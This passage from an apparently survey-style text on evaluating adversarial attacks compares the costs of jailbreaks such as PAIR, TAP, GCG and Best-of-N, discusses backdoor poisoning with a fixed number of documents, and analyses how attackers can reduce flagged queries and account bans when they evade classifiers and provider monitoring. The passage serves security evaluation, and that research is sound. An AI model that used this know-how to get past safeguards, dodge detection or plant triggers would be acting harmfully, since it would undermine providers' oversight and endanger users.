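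To study this trade-off, He and colleagues counted the target calls and attacker calls each attack made to reach success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. ReNeLLM generally needed the fewest target calls but many attacker calls. It checks whether each rewritten request is still harmful and, if not, tries again before sending anything to the target. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more target calls but far fewer attacker calls.

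One attack is clearly more efficient than another if it uses less of one resource and no more of the other. No attack that relies on a second model used the least of both resources at all three success rates.

The trade-off also varies between targets. With at most 20 target calls per request, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-5 and made an average of 45.0 attacker calls per request. ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% with 26.0 attacker calls, so an attacker could reasonably choose either. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, TAP succeeded on 12% with 46.4 attacker calls and ReNeLLM on 54% with 18.7, which leaves little reason to use TAP.

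He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the length of replies, the provider's prices and the work of writing templates. CodeAttack, for example, makes no attacker calls because people wrote its eight templates in advance. Target calls are also a poor unit for GCG on a private copy of a model. A GCG step takes far more computation than a template step, but they would count the same because each produces one reply.

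### Cost per success

Instead of comparing whole curves, an evaluator can divide the cost by the success rate. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define

cost per success = average effort per goal / success rate

The average includes effort spent on goals the attack never reached. Miah and colleagues measure effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in attempts or search iterations for others, so they don't compare the attacks directly. They report only how many times more effort each attack takes against a defended model than against the same model undefended.

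In this invented example, a thorough attack succeeds on 90% of goals and averages 30 target calls per goal, while a quick attack succeeds on 60% and averages six.

- Thorough attack: 30 / 0.90 = 33.3 calls per success
- Quick attack: 6 / 0.60 = 10 calls per success

An attacker who is content with any success should prefer the quick attack. With 300 calls and plenty of goals to choose from, they could try the quick attack on about 50 goals and expect 30 successes, or try the thorough attack on about ten and expect nine. But an attacker who needs one particular answer may prefer the thorough attack, which gives them a 90% chance of getting it instead of 60%.

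They could also try the quick attack first and use the thorough one only if it fails. This would succeed on at least 90% of goals. If the thorough attack needs its usual 30 calls on the remaining 40% of goals, they would average 6 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 calls per goal. Those goals are probably harder than usual, which would raise the average, but it couldn't exceed 36.

Cost per success also depends on when the attack gives up. In the invented example at the start, attack X reached three of five goals with an average of 4.8 calls per goal, or 8 calls per success. Attack Y reached four with an average of 6.2, or 7.75 per success. X's successes all came within two calls, and it made eight more calls on each of the other two goals without success. If it had stopped after two calls per goal, it would have reached the same three goals with eight calls in total, or 2.7 per success. Y needs at least 7.25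 calls per success at any limit. An evaluator should therefore calculate the cost at several limits, or use the best limit for each attack, chosen on a separate set of goals.

An average also hides how many rounds the hardest requests take, which matters to an attacker who needs the answer to one of them. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) compares two models built from the same base, one of them trained further with reinforcement learning. The attack eventually succeeded on every request against both. The average number of rounds rose from 5.3 without the extra training to 16.9 with it, while the number for the hardest request rose from 196 to 926.

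Some published prices leave out failures. *The Trojan Example* estimates that five rounds cost $0.0185 and describes this as less than two cents per jailbreak, but that is the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If half of such attempts failed, each successful jailbreak would cost $0.037 on average.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

The cost of a successful attack also depends on whether the attacker can reuse it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It counts a technique as universal if it works on more than 75% of test requests in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

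In July 2026, researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks on each of several models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost for those models.

A price per universal jailbreak isn't comparable with a price per successful request. An attacker who used a $58 jailbreak for 100 requests would pay 58 cents per request to find it, plus the cost of sending the requests, while someone who wanted a single answer would pay the full $58.

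Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has their testing tools, and caution that the result measures relative difficulty, not an absolute price. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which might find a jailbreak more cheaply or succeed where random search found nothing. The cost of queries also doesn't include an expert's time.

### Discounting success for extra calls

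*Beyond Attack Success Rate* combines success and cost in a single score. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − c × (K / N)²

K is the number of target calls after the first, N is the maximum allowed value of K, and c sets the size of the penalty. The final score is the average over all requests. The paper sets c to 0.2, so even the slowest success scores 0.8, but it doesn't explain this choice.

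An evaluator could change which attack wins one of the paper's own comparisons by slightly adjusting c, a value nobody has justified. On a Mistral model, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and PAP, which makes a single attempt with a persuasive rewrite, succeeded on 25%. PAIR's score falls to 24.8% with c = 0.2, just behind PAP, but only to 25.1% with c = 0.19, just ahead.

The penalty also depends on each attack's own limit, and a higher limit shrinks the penalty for the same number of calls. An attack that makes 20 extra calls loses 0.2 points with a limit of 20, but only 0.0013 with a limit of 250. PAIR used all 20 of its iterations on every request, so each success received the full penalty, and all its scores are exactly 80% of its ordinary success rates. GCG had a limit of 250 steps, and the paper counted only the steps up to the one that produced its best string.

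The paper justifies the penalty on the grounds that every call gives the provider another chance to detect the attack. This makes sense for PAIR against an online service. But GCG requires the model's weights, so the attacker would normally run its search on a private copy that nobody is monitoring.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* recommends reporting the ordinary success rate alongside the discounted one, which lets readers see the size of the penalty. But they still can't work out how an attack would rank for an attacker with a different budget. A success-budget curve shows this without a weight.

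### Counting poisoned documents

The unit matters for attacks on training data too. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. Researchers have often measured the attacker's effort as a share of that data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more data, so this unit makes them seem harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work with 100.

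The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attacker would have had to plant the same number of documents for either model, but the attack seems about 20 times easier against the largest when measured as a share of training data.

Assuming that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data greatly overstates the work involved. At the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the data would be about 7,100 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. A developer who relied on this estimate might dismiss an attack that one person could carry out.

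Souly and colleagues also added poisoned examples when fine-tuning a model to make it answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the attack.

These results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for the largest current models, or for goals more ambitious than making a model produce gibberish. A document count also doesn't measure how hard it is to get the documents into the training data, which could be easy on the open web and very hard in a company's private collection.

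### Matching the unit to the attacker

The threat model should already specify the attacker's resource limits. The evaluator should measure attacks mainly in units of the resource this attacker would run out of first.

| Attacker | Main unit | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Has a private copy of the model | FLOPs | Running time and hardware |
| Has to finish by a deadline | Running time | Hardware and target calls |
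| Uses an online service that limits or monitors queries | Target calls | Attacker calls and money |
| Wants as many successes as possible from a paid service | Money per success | Success rate at several spending limits |
| Plants documents in training data | Number of documents | How the attacker gets them into the data |

If two resources are scarce, the evaluator should set a limit on each instead of adding them together. For example, a test might allow 20 target calls and $5 per goal. Converting calls into dollars would require a price for the risk of losing an account, which is usually a guess. (That risk can be much higher for queries that the defence flags.)

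The evaluator should also publish a record of each attempt, with the number of calls to each model, the input and output token counts, the running time and the result. Others can then recalculate the ranking when prices change or when their attacker has a different budget. For the ivory seller in the threat-model form, the main unit would be uploads, because the site limits them. Preparing each photograph on a home computer costs almost nothing, so an attack that uses an hour of computation to save one upload could be worthwhile.

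## When detected queries cost more than others

If the marketplace closes an account after a few refused photographs, a refusal hurts the ivory seller far more than a published picture does, but counting uploads weights the two equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this difference is normal for systems that detect bad content, so the total number of queries is an incomplete measure of an attack's burden on the attacker.

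A query is flagged if the target classifies it as bad, whatever it contains. A
picture of a puppy that a nudity filter blocks by mistake is flagged, while an indecent picture that gets past the filter is not. Flagged queries can lead a provider to slow down, suspend or close the user's account. On other queries, the attacker spends little more than time or the query fee.

### Pricing a flagged query

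An evaluator can give the two kinds of query separate prices:

total cost = flagged queries × their price + other queries × their price

Suppose attack A makes 10,000 queries, of which 5,000 are flagged, and attack B makes 60,000, of which 500 are flagged. B makes 4,500 fewer flagged queries but 54,500 more unflagged ones, so it costs less in total if a flagged query costs more than about 12.1 times as much as an unflagged one (54,500 / 4,500). The table gives the total costs if an unflagged query costs 1.

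| Price of a flagged query | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 64,500 |
| 20 | 105,000 | 69,500 |
| 1,000 | 5,005,000 | 559,500 |

Debenedetti and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, with a base price for every query and a surcharge for each flagged one. In their version, B becomes cheaper at a surcharge of 11.1, so anyone quoting a price ratio should say which version they mean.

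One way to estimate the cost of a flag is from the price of an account. If the service closes an account after 20 flags, A needs 250 accounts and B needs 25. At $2 per account and a tenth of a cent per query, A costs $510 and B costs $110, even though B makes six times as many queries.

This calculation spreads the price of an account evenly over 20 flags, although the first 19 cost nothing and the twentieth costs the whole account. The difference hardly matters for an attack with thousands of flags, but an attack with only 15 would lose no account. For small attacks, it is better to count the lost accounts directly.

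### Why label-only attacks attract so many flags

An attacker who wants to get an indecent picture past a filter, and who sees only the filter's labels, usually searches for the decision boundary, where the label changes from "bad" to "acceptable". The attacker starts with the original picture, which the filter blocks, and a very different one, which it accepts. They test the image halfway between the two, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. The filter blocks about half of these test images.

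The attack then tries changes in other directions to find where the boundary is closer to the original picture. This also produces flags, because a test close to the boundary can easily fall on the flagged side, and the attack can locate the boundary only by getting results from both sides.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries that five such attacks made against an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet isn't a security task, so they treated each photograph's original label as the "bad" one. The share of queries flagged ranged from 50% to 84% and was highest for the Boundary Attack, the oldest of the five. HopSkipJump, a later attack, needed 1,752 queries to reach a set perturbation size, and 953 of them were flagged.

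### What the redesigned attacks achieved

The "eggs" in the paper's title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Repeatedly halving the range of floors takes few drops but may break several eggs, while going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take a drop from every floor. Flagged queries are like broken eggs, and Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to have fewer of them in exchange for making more queries overall.

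The table compares the original and redesigned versions of three attacks on ImageNet. The counts are medians per image, some of them calculated from the published ratios. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the price ratio above which the redesigned version is cheaper than the original.

| Attack | Flagged queries, original and redesigned | Other queries, original and redesigned | Break-even price ratio |
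|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 and 103 | 84 and about 290 | 1.4 |
| OPT | 4,975 and 686 | 4,756 and about 1.7 million | 390 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 and about 610 | 799 and about 1.1 million | 3,300 |

RayS measures the size of a change differently from OPT and HopSkipJump, so its counts of flagged queries aren't comparable with theirs. Across all the tests, the redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. OPT had the largest reduction, but only because the original made so many flagged queries. The redesigned HopSkipJump still made fewer than the redesigned OPT, so an evaluator should report the number of flagged queries as well as the percentage saved.

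One version of RayS beat the original no matter how much more weight flagged queries were given, since it made 1.77 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones. The redesigned HopSkipJump is much harder to justify, because it avoids about 340 flagged queries per image by making more than a million extra queries.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the real ratio of a detected query's cost to an undetected one's, which Debenedetti and colleagues could only guess. They noted that Facebook let users put 1,000 photographs in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they took to mean five to ten. They estimated the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, assuming that new accounts are the main expense and the attack lasts no more than a few days. The break-even point for HopSkipJump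 falls inside this range, so the estimate doesn't settle which version is cheaper, though it does for RayS.

They also ran RayS against a commercial nudity detector, using 200 images. The original attack needed 225 queries per image, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. They estimated that under a rule like Facebook's, the original would use up 25 accounts per image and the redesigned version 12. The estimate assumes that the attacker abandons an account at its first one-day restriction, so the ratio of the two numbers is more reliable than the numbers themselves.

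The detector's owner didn't penalise flags, since customers buy the service to check indecent pictures. The researchers had to count the flags themselves and consider how a real social network would have penalised them. They recommend that evaluations report both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can decide how much weight to give flagged queries.

Even a transfer attack can produce flags, because every submitted image that fails to fool the filter is itself a flagged query.

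### When ordinary queries add up

Minimising only flagged queries ignores the accounts or time that all the other queries require under a rate limit. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attack on X (formerly Twitter) that makes 100 flagged queries and a million others. If an account closes after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. With a limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, an attacker who opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit would need about 400 accounts for the other queries. An attacker who used only the original ten accounts would need about six weeks.

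Their attacks take the price ratio as input and try to minimise total cost, using the formula above with the price of an ordinary query set to 1. The boundary search becomes the usual halving method at a ratio of 1 and the one-floor-at-a-time method at an infinite ratio.

The attacks were compared at the same total cost, by how small a change to the image each could find. On one ImageNet classifier, when a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, adapting HopSkipJump reduced the median change from 23.72 to 12.28. When a flagged query cost only twice as much, adapting the attack reduced the change from 2.24 to 2.13. At that ratio, an adapted version of another attack, GeoDA, did slightly worse than the original. Adapting an attack is clearly useful when the costs are very unequal, but may not be worth the effort otherwise.

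The adapted attacks also beat Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted, the setting it was designed for. So a later attack may need fewer flagged queries than the number published for an earlier one.

### Would a few hundred flags already be too many?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, call the redesigned attacks a promising first step but object that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender. If they are right, weighting every flag equally is misleading, because the attack may be over once someone investigates. B's 500 flags would then be as bad for the attacker as A's 5,000.

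The objection seems strongest for a system inside a company, such as an intrusion detector, where a person may look at each alarm. It applies less obviously to a large social network, which blocks huge numbers of pictures every day. Eykholt and colleagues don't measure how many flags it takes to alert a defender in either case.

An evaluator can allow for both possibilities by plotting the success rate against the number of flags allowed, as in a success-budget curve. A defender who would notice 20 flags can read the success rate at 20. For the ivory seller, the evaluator can count refused photographs. If the site closed an account after five refusals, the seller's two accounts would allow at most ten. For an attack that usually fails, that is a much tighter limit than 40 uploads.

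Besides flagging individual queries, some systems look for suspicious sequences of queries, such as many near-identical images, even if the classifier accepts most of them. Debenedetti and colleagues left such monitoring out of their measure, so an attack with few flags isn't necessarily hard to notice.

### Warnings and bans on language-model services

Flags are harder to count on a language-model service than on an image filter, where the answer itself is the flag. A chatbot's refusal may not count against the user, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A prompt could also presumably count against the user even if the model answered it, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users over their prompts.

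The penalties resemble those on social networks. Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or ban a user, and its policy prohibits jailbreaking without permission and returning through another account after a ban. For API customers, warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include one on identity verification, which would make replacement accounts harder to get wherever it applied.

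OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes escalating penalties for organisations that use GPT-5 and later models through the API. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single user of a customer's product, and cannot currently reverse that block. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary loss of access for suspicious cybersecurity activity, and acknowledges the system may occasionally flag legitimate research. For ordinary accounts, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters as a reason for a warning, and continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation.

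One of these measures doesn't fit the cost formula, in which an ordinary query costs the same before and after a flag. After many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from the account to certain models, including requests on unrelated subjects. These checks can slow down replies, so a flag can raise the cost of the ordinary queries that follow it.

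None of these policies gives the number of flags that leads to a ban, so an evaluator can't use them to calculate the cost of a flag. Enforcement figures don't give that number either. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half, and a later update from Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. In that period the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

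Bans are evidently common, but these totals include bans for every reason, such as signing up from an unsupported country. They also don't show how many accounts were used to attempt a jailbreak without being banned. The almost eightfold increase could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection.

### What jailbreak evaluations leave out

Jailbreak evaluations don't appear to count flags. In the target-call budget of He and colleagues, a flagged call counts the same as any other. Timm and colleagues calculate dollar prices from the tokens an attack uses and the provider's rates, and the cost per success of Miah and colleagues has no separate term for flags. The detailed records that Nguyen and colleagues recommend include failed calls and retries but not flags.

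An attacker may also soon lose a new jailbreak they paid to find, if flagged queries help the provider identify and block it. Timm and colleagues adapted published prompts instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely circulated versions.

The results also depend on the type of account. Both companies have programmes that give approved security and biology researchers access with fewer restrictions, and a researcher may also arrange with a provider to test jailbreaks without risking a ban. If an account is exempt only from penalties, the measured success rate may be accurate while the measured cost is too low. Suppose an attack makes 2,000 calls at one cent each, for a total of $20 on the exempt account, and 1,000 of the calls are flagged. If an ordinary account closed after 50 flags and a new one cost $15, the attacker would need 20 accounts and pay $320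 in all.

If the researcher's account also has weaker filters, the reported success rate may be higher than an ordinary user would achieve. An evaluation should therefore state what kind of account it used and which safeguards were active.

Ideally, the provider would leave its normal monitoring on, suspend only the penalties, and give the evaluator the log. The evaluator could then report how many calls were flagged and when an ordinary account would have received a warning or lost access. Without the provider's help, an evaluator can count refusals and error messages, but should report them as refusals and errors, not as flags.

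## Counting repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request may answer the same request on the next attempt. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many attempts to make at each goal and how to combine the results. A one-shot rate is the share of goals on which a single attempt succeeds. A best-of-K rate is the share of goals on which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

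The one-shot rate and the best-of-K rate matter to different attackers. Suppose someone hides instructions in a public web page, and 10,000 AI agents each read the page once. If the one-shot rate is 1%, the attacker can expect to hijack about 100 agents and has no use for a best-of-K rate. But someone who wants one particular answer from a chatbot can keep asking, so they care about the best-of-K rate, where K is the number of attempts they can make before they give up or lose their account.

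### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 60% after 90 and 98% after 392.

The last figure comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. Huang and colleagues had introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

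Generation Exploitation collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if that reply passed the judge. GCG refined its string of tokens for 500 steps, then collected one reply to the final version.

If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.56% chance per reply would produce a success rate of 89% over 392 replies. The published figures could therefore come from an attack whose individual replies almost always fail, so they don't establish that it is more effective than GCG. GCG did use a lot of computation before its one reply, but the comparison left out the earlier strings it had produced, some of which might have worked where the final one failed. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would try 392 of GCG's 500 strings and count a success if any of them worked.

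### Why the average chance is not enough

Using a published one-shot rate as p in the formula can give badly wrong results, because the rate is an average over goals that may have very different chances of success. The three invented models below all have a one-shot rate of 5%.

| Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every goal | 5% | 40% | 92% |
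| 10% on half the goals, none on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% on one goal in 20, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Extra attempts don't help on goals where the attack always succeeds or always fails. For a given average one-shot success rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when all goals have the same chance of success. Putting the average one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound for independent attempts, and the true best-of-K rate may be far below it.

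A model's settings can change the spread of these chances without changing their average. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment by Huang and colleagues with 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures.

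At a low temperature, a request tends to get the same result every time. Raising the temperature gave many requests that had almost never worked a small chance of success and made some others less likely to succeed, so the average success rate hardly changed. Over 49 attempts, however, a small chance often produces at least one success. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but for an attacker who gets one reply from this model, the setting made little difference over most of the range. It mattered more on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the success rate for a single attempt also rose with temperature.

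An evaluator can avoid the problem by collecting several replies to each goal and working out the best-of-K rate goal by goal. If s of the n replies to a goal are successes, the estimate for that goal is

1 − (ways to choose K of the n − s failures) / (ways to choose K of the n replies)

Suppose two of ten replies are successes and K is five. Of the 252 ways to choose five replies from the ten, 56 include no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. The best-of-5 rate is the average of these estimates over all the goals. The method works only when K is no larger than the number of replies sampled and the attempts don't depend on each other. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each failure, so the evaluator has to run it for K rounds to measure its success rate over K rounds.

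### Attempt counts in system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, includes results from the security company Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Gray Swan selected the benchmark's attacks from those people devised in an open competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models.

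The table shows the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the other models come from a chart by Anthropic that Willison describes. The last two columns show the rates the formula would give if every goal had the same chance of success.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Predicted, 10 | Predicted, 100 |
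|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | 100% |

All three models do better than the formula predicts, which suggests that some goals were much harder to reach than others. For Opus 4.5, more than a third of the goals were still unreached after 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have about the same one-shot rate, but after 100 attempts 12.2% of goals were still unreached on GPT-5.1 and only 8.0% on Gemini. The attack success rate on Gemini is 2.7 times the rate on Opus 4.5 after one attempt, but about 1.5 times after 100.

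The three Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark of agents using tools, although VentureBeat presents them as results for coding. For coding, Anthropic used another Gray Swan product, Shade, which changes its attacks in response to earlier failures. In the table below, extended thinking means the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Model in the coding test | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
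|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5 without it | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 without it | 29.9% | 87.5% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 0.3% chance per attempt would give about a 45% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, and 0.7% would give about 75%. An attacker that learns from its failures should do better, yet Shade did far worse. Either a few scenarios accounted for most of the successes, or Shade kept returning to approaches that didn't work.

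Whether a safeguard appears to help can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer, extra safeguards on Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking cut the attack success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them, so they showed no benefit against a persistent attacker.

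The apparent rise to 92.9% probably means little. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios, and the two rates differ by a single scenario. The small sample also weakens the test's most impressive result, that Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario. If there were 14 scenarios, an attacker who could succeed within 200 attempts in 19% of similar scenarios would still fail in all 14 one time in 20. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks.

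In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Such a ranking should be reported with the number of attempts allowed, because one model can be harder to break than another on the first attempt but no harder on the hundredth.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Thousands of attempts per goal are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the best-of-K rate from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced Best-of-N in 2024, reported success rates of 89% against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 variations of each request. They found that the rate rose along a smooth curve, approximately a power law:

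−ln(ASR) = a × K^(−b)

The values of a and b come from the data. Suppose the success rate is 37% at 100 attempts and 61% at 1,000, so that −ln(ASR) falls from 1 to 0.5. The formula then predicts that it will halve again to 0.25 by 10,000 attempts, when the success rate will be 78%.

SABER, a method that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, starts from the differences between goals. It describes the goals' chances of success with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When K is large, this leads to

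best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

C and α come from fitting the distribution to the results of the smaller test. A low α means many goals have a chance of success close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. With α = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the share of goals the attack hasn't achieved. Using 100 attempts per goal, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

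Modelling the whole distribution helps with goals that have had no successes. A goal with a true success chance of 0.1% per attempt will usually show no success in 100 attempts, but it has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000. An evaluator who relied on the observed rate of zero would predict that the goal would never succeed.

Both formulas predict a success rate that approaches 100% as K grows, so neither allows for goals that are impossible. A short test can't show whether such goals exist. For example, the published results for Opus 4.5 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark fit a model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest. They fit almost equally well if the chance on the rest is one in 10,000.

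| Attempts | Reported | If the other 37% can't succeed | If the other 37% have a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| 10,000 | Not reported | 63.0% | 86.4% |

The example shows how far apart two predictions can be even when both fit everything the evaluator has measured. Neither column is a forecast for Opus 4.5, because other distributions would also fit the three numbers.

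Predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from results at 100 is reasonable if the prediction method has already worked on similar models with the same attack, but a prediction for 100,000 attempts is mostly a guess about the hardest goals. A fitted curve also can't support a claim that a goal is safe. Even after 100 failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The prediction applies only while the attacker repeats the same attack on the same system, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a better method at attempt 500 or loses their account at attempt 50.

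### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can produce a high success rate, a new jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 attempts without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat by sending each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues unchanged 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. The judge marked at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests.

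Chu and colleagues reported a 31% success rate for unchanged requests with one reply each. The best of their 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. Most of these jailbreaks may therefore have been less effective than repeating the unchanged request.

That conclusion is tentative, because the 83% comes from a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly harmful, which makes success easier for any method. And an attacker can use a temperature that high only if the service lets them set it.

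Nguyen and colleagues avoided the temperature problem by using a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. They then collected 100 replies per request.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
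| Keyword check | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 50% |
| One researcher's reading | About 42% |

The researcher read the replies informally, without written criteria, but largely agreed with Qwen3 on the requests where it had found a success. A rate of around 40% or 50% is a large change from zero. If every request had the same chance of success, 0.7% per reply would be enough to reach 50% over 100 replies. At that rate, a test of 50 requests with one reply each would find no successes about 70% of the time, so an evaluator could easily mistake the model for one that never complies.

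Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without removing the model's ability to give them. They present this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent text that the judge wrongly classified as harmful.

An unchanged request is also a fairly weak baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a stronger one, because varying the request at random takes hardly any more effort.

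The number of attempts can also change which of two jailbreaks ranks higher, as in the earlier comparisons by target calls. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which puts the request inside a layered science-fiction story, with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. They used Qwen3 to judge the replies.

| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% with one reply | 66% with five replies |
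| Rewording | 64% with five searches of up to five rounds | 16% with one search of up to five rounds |

Rewording led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. With 50 requests, each rate has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the revised test also gave the rewording attack one starting point instead of five, and each revision depends on what came before. Rewording's drop from 64% to 16% therefore reflects a narrower search as well as fewer replies. Rewording also needs additional model calls to write and check its prompts, so the revised test still isn't equal in every respect.

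### Can the attacker tell which attempt worked?

A best-of-K rate reflects what an attacker can achieve only if the attacker can recognise a success. In an experiment, the judge identifies the successes. An attacker who wants an insulting message can read ten replies and choose one, but an attacker who wants technical instructions may receive 100 confident answers, only one of them correct, and have no way of knowing which. An attacker who plants a prompt injection may never find out what the agent did unless the attack sends information back.

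Huang and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by having a separate scoring model choose one of the 392 replies before the judge saw it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate was only modestly lower this way than when the judge chose. But the scoring model was an unusually good substitute for the judge, because Huang and colleagues had trained it in the same way, on different examples from the same source. A real attacker could be much worse at picking out the right reply.

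An evaluator can report both the best-of-K rate and the share of goals on which the attacker's own selection method picks a real success. If those rates are 60% and 20%, an attacker who can test the answers has a 60% chance of getting what they want, while one who must rely on the selection method has a 20% chance.

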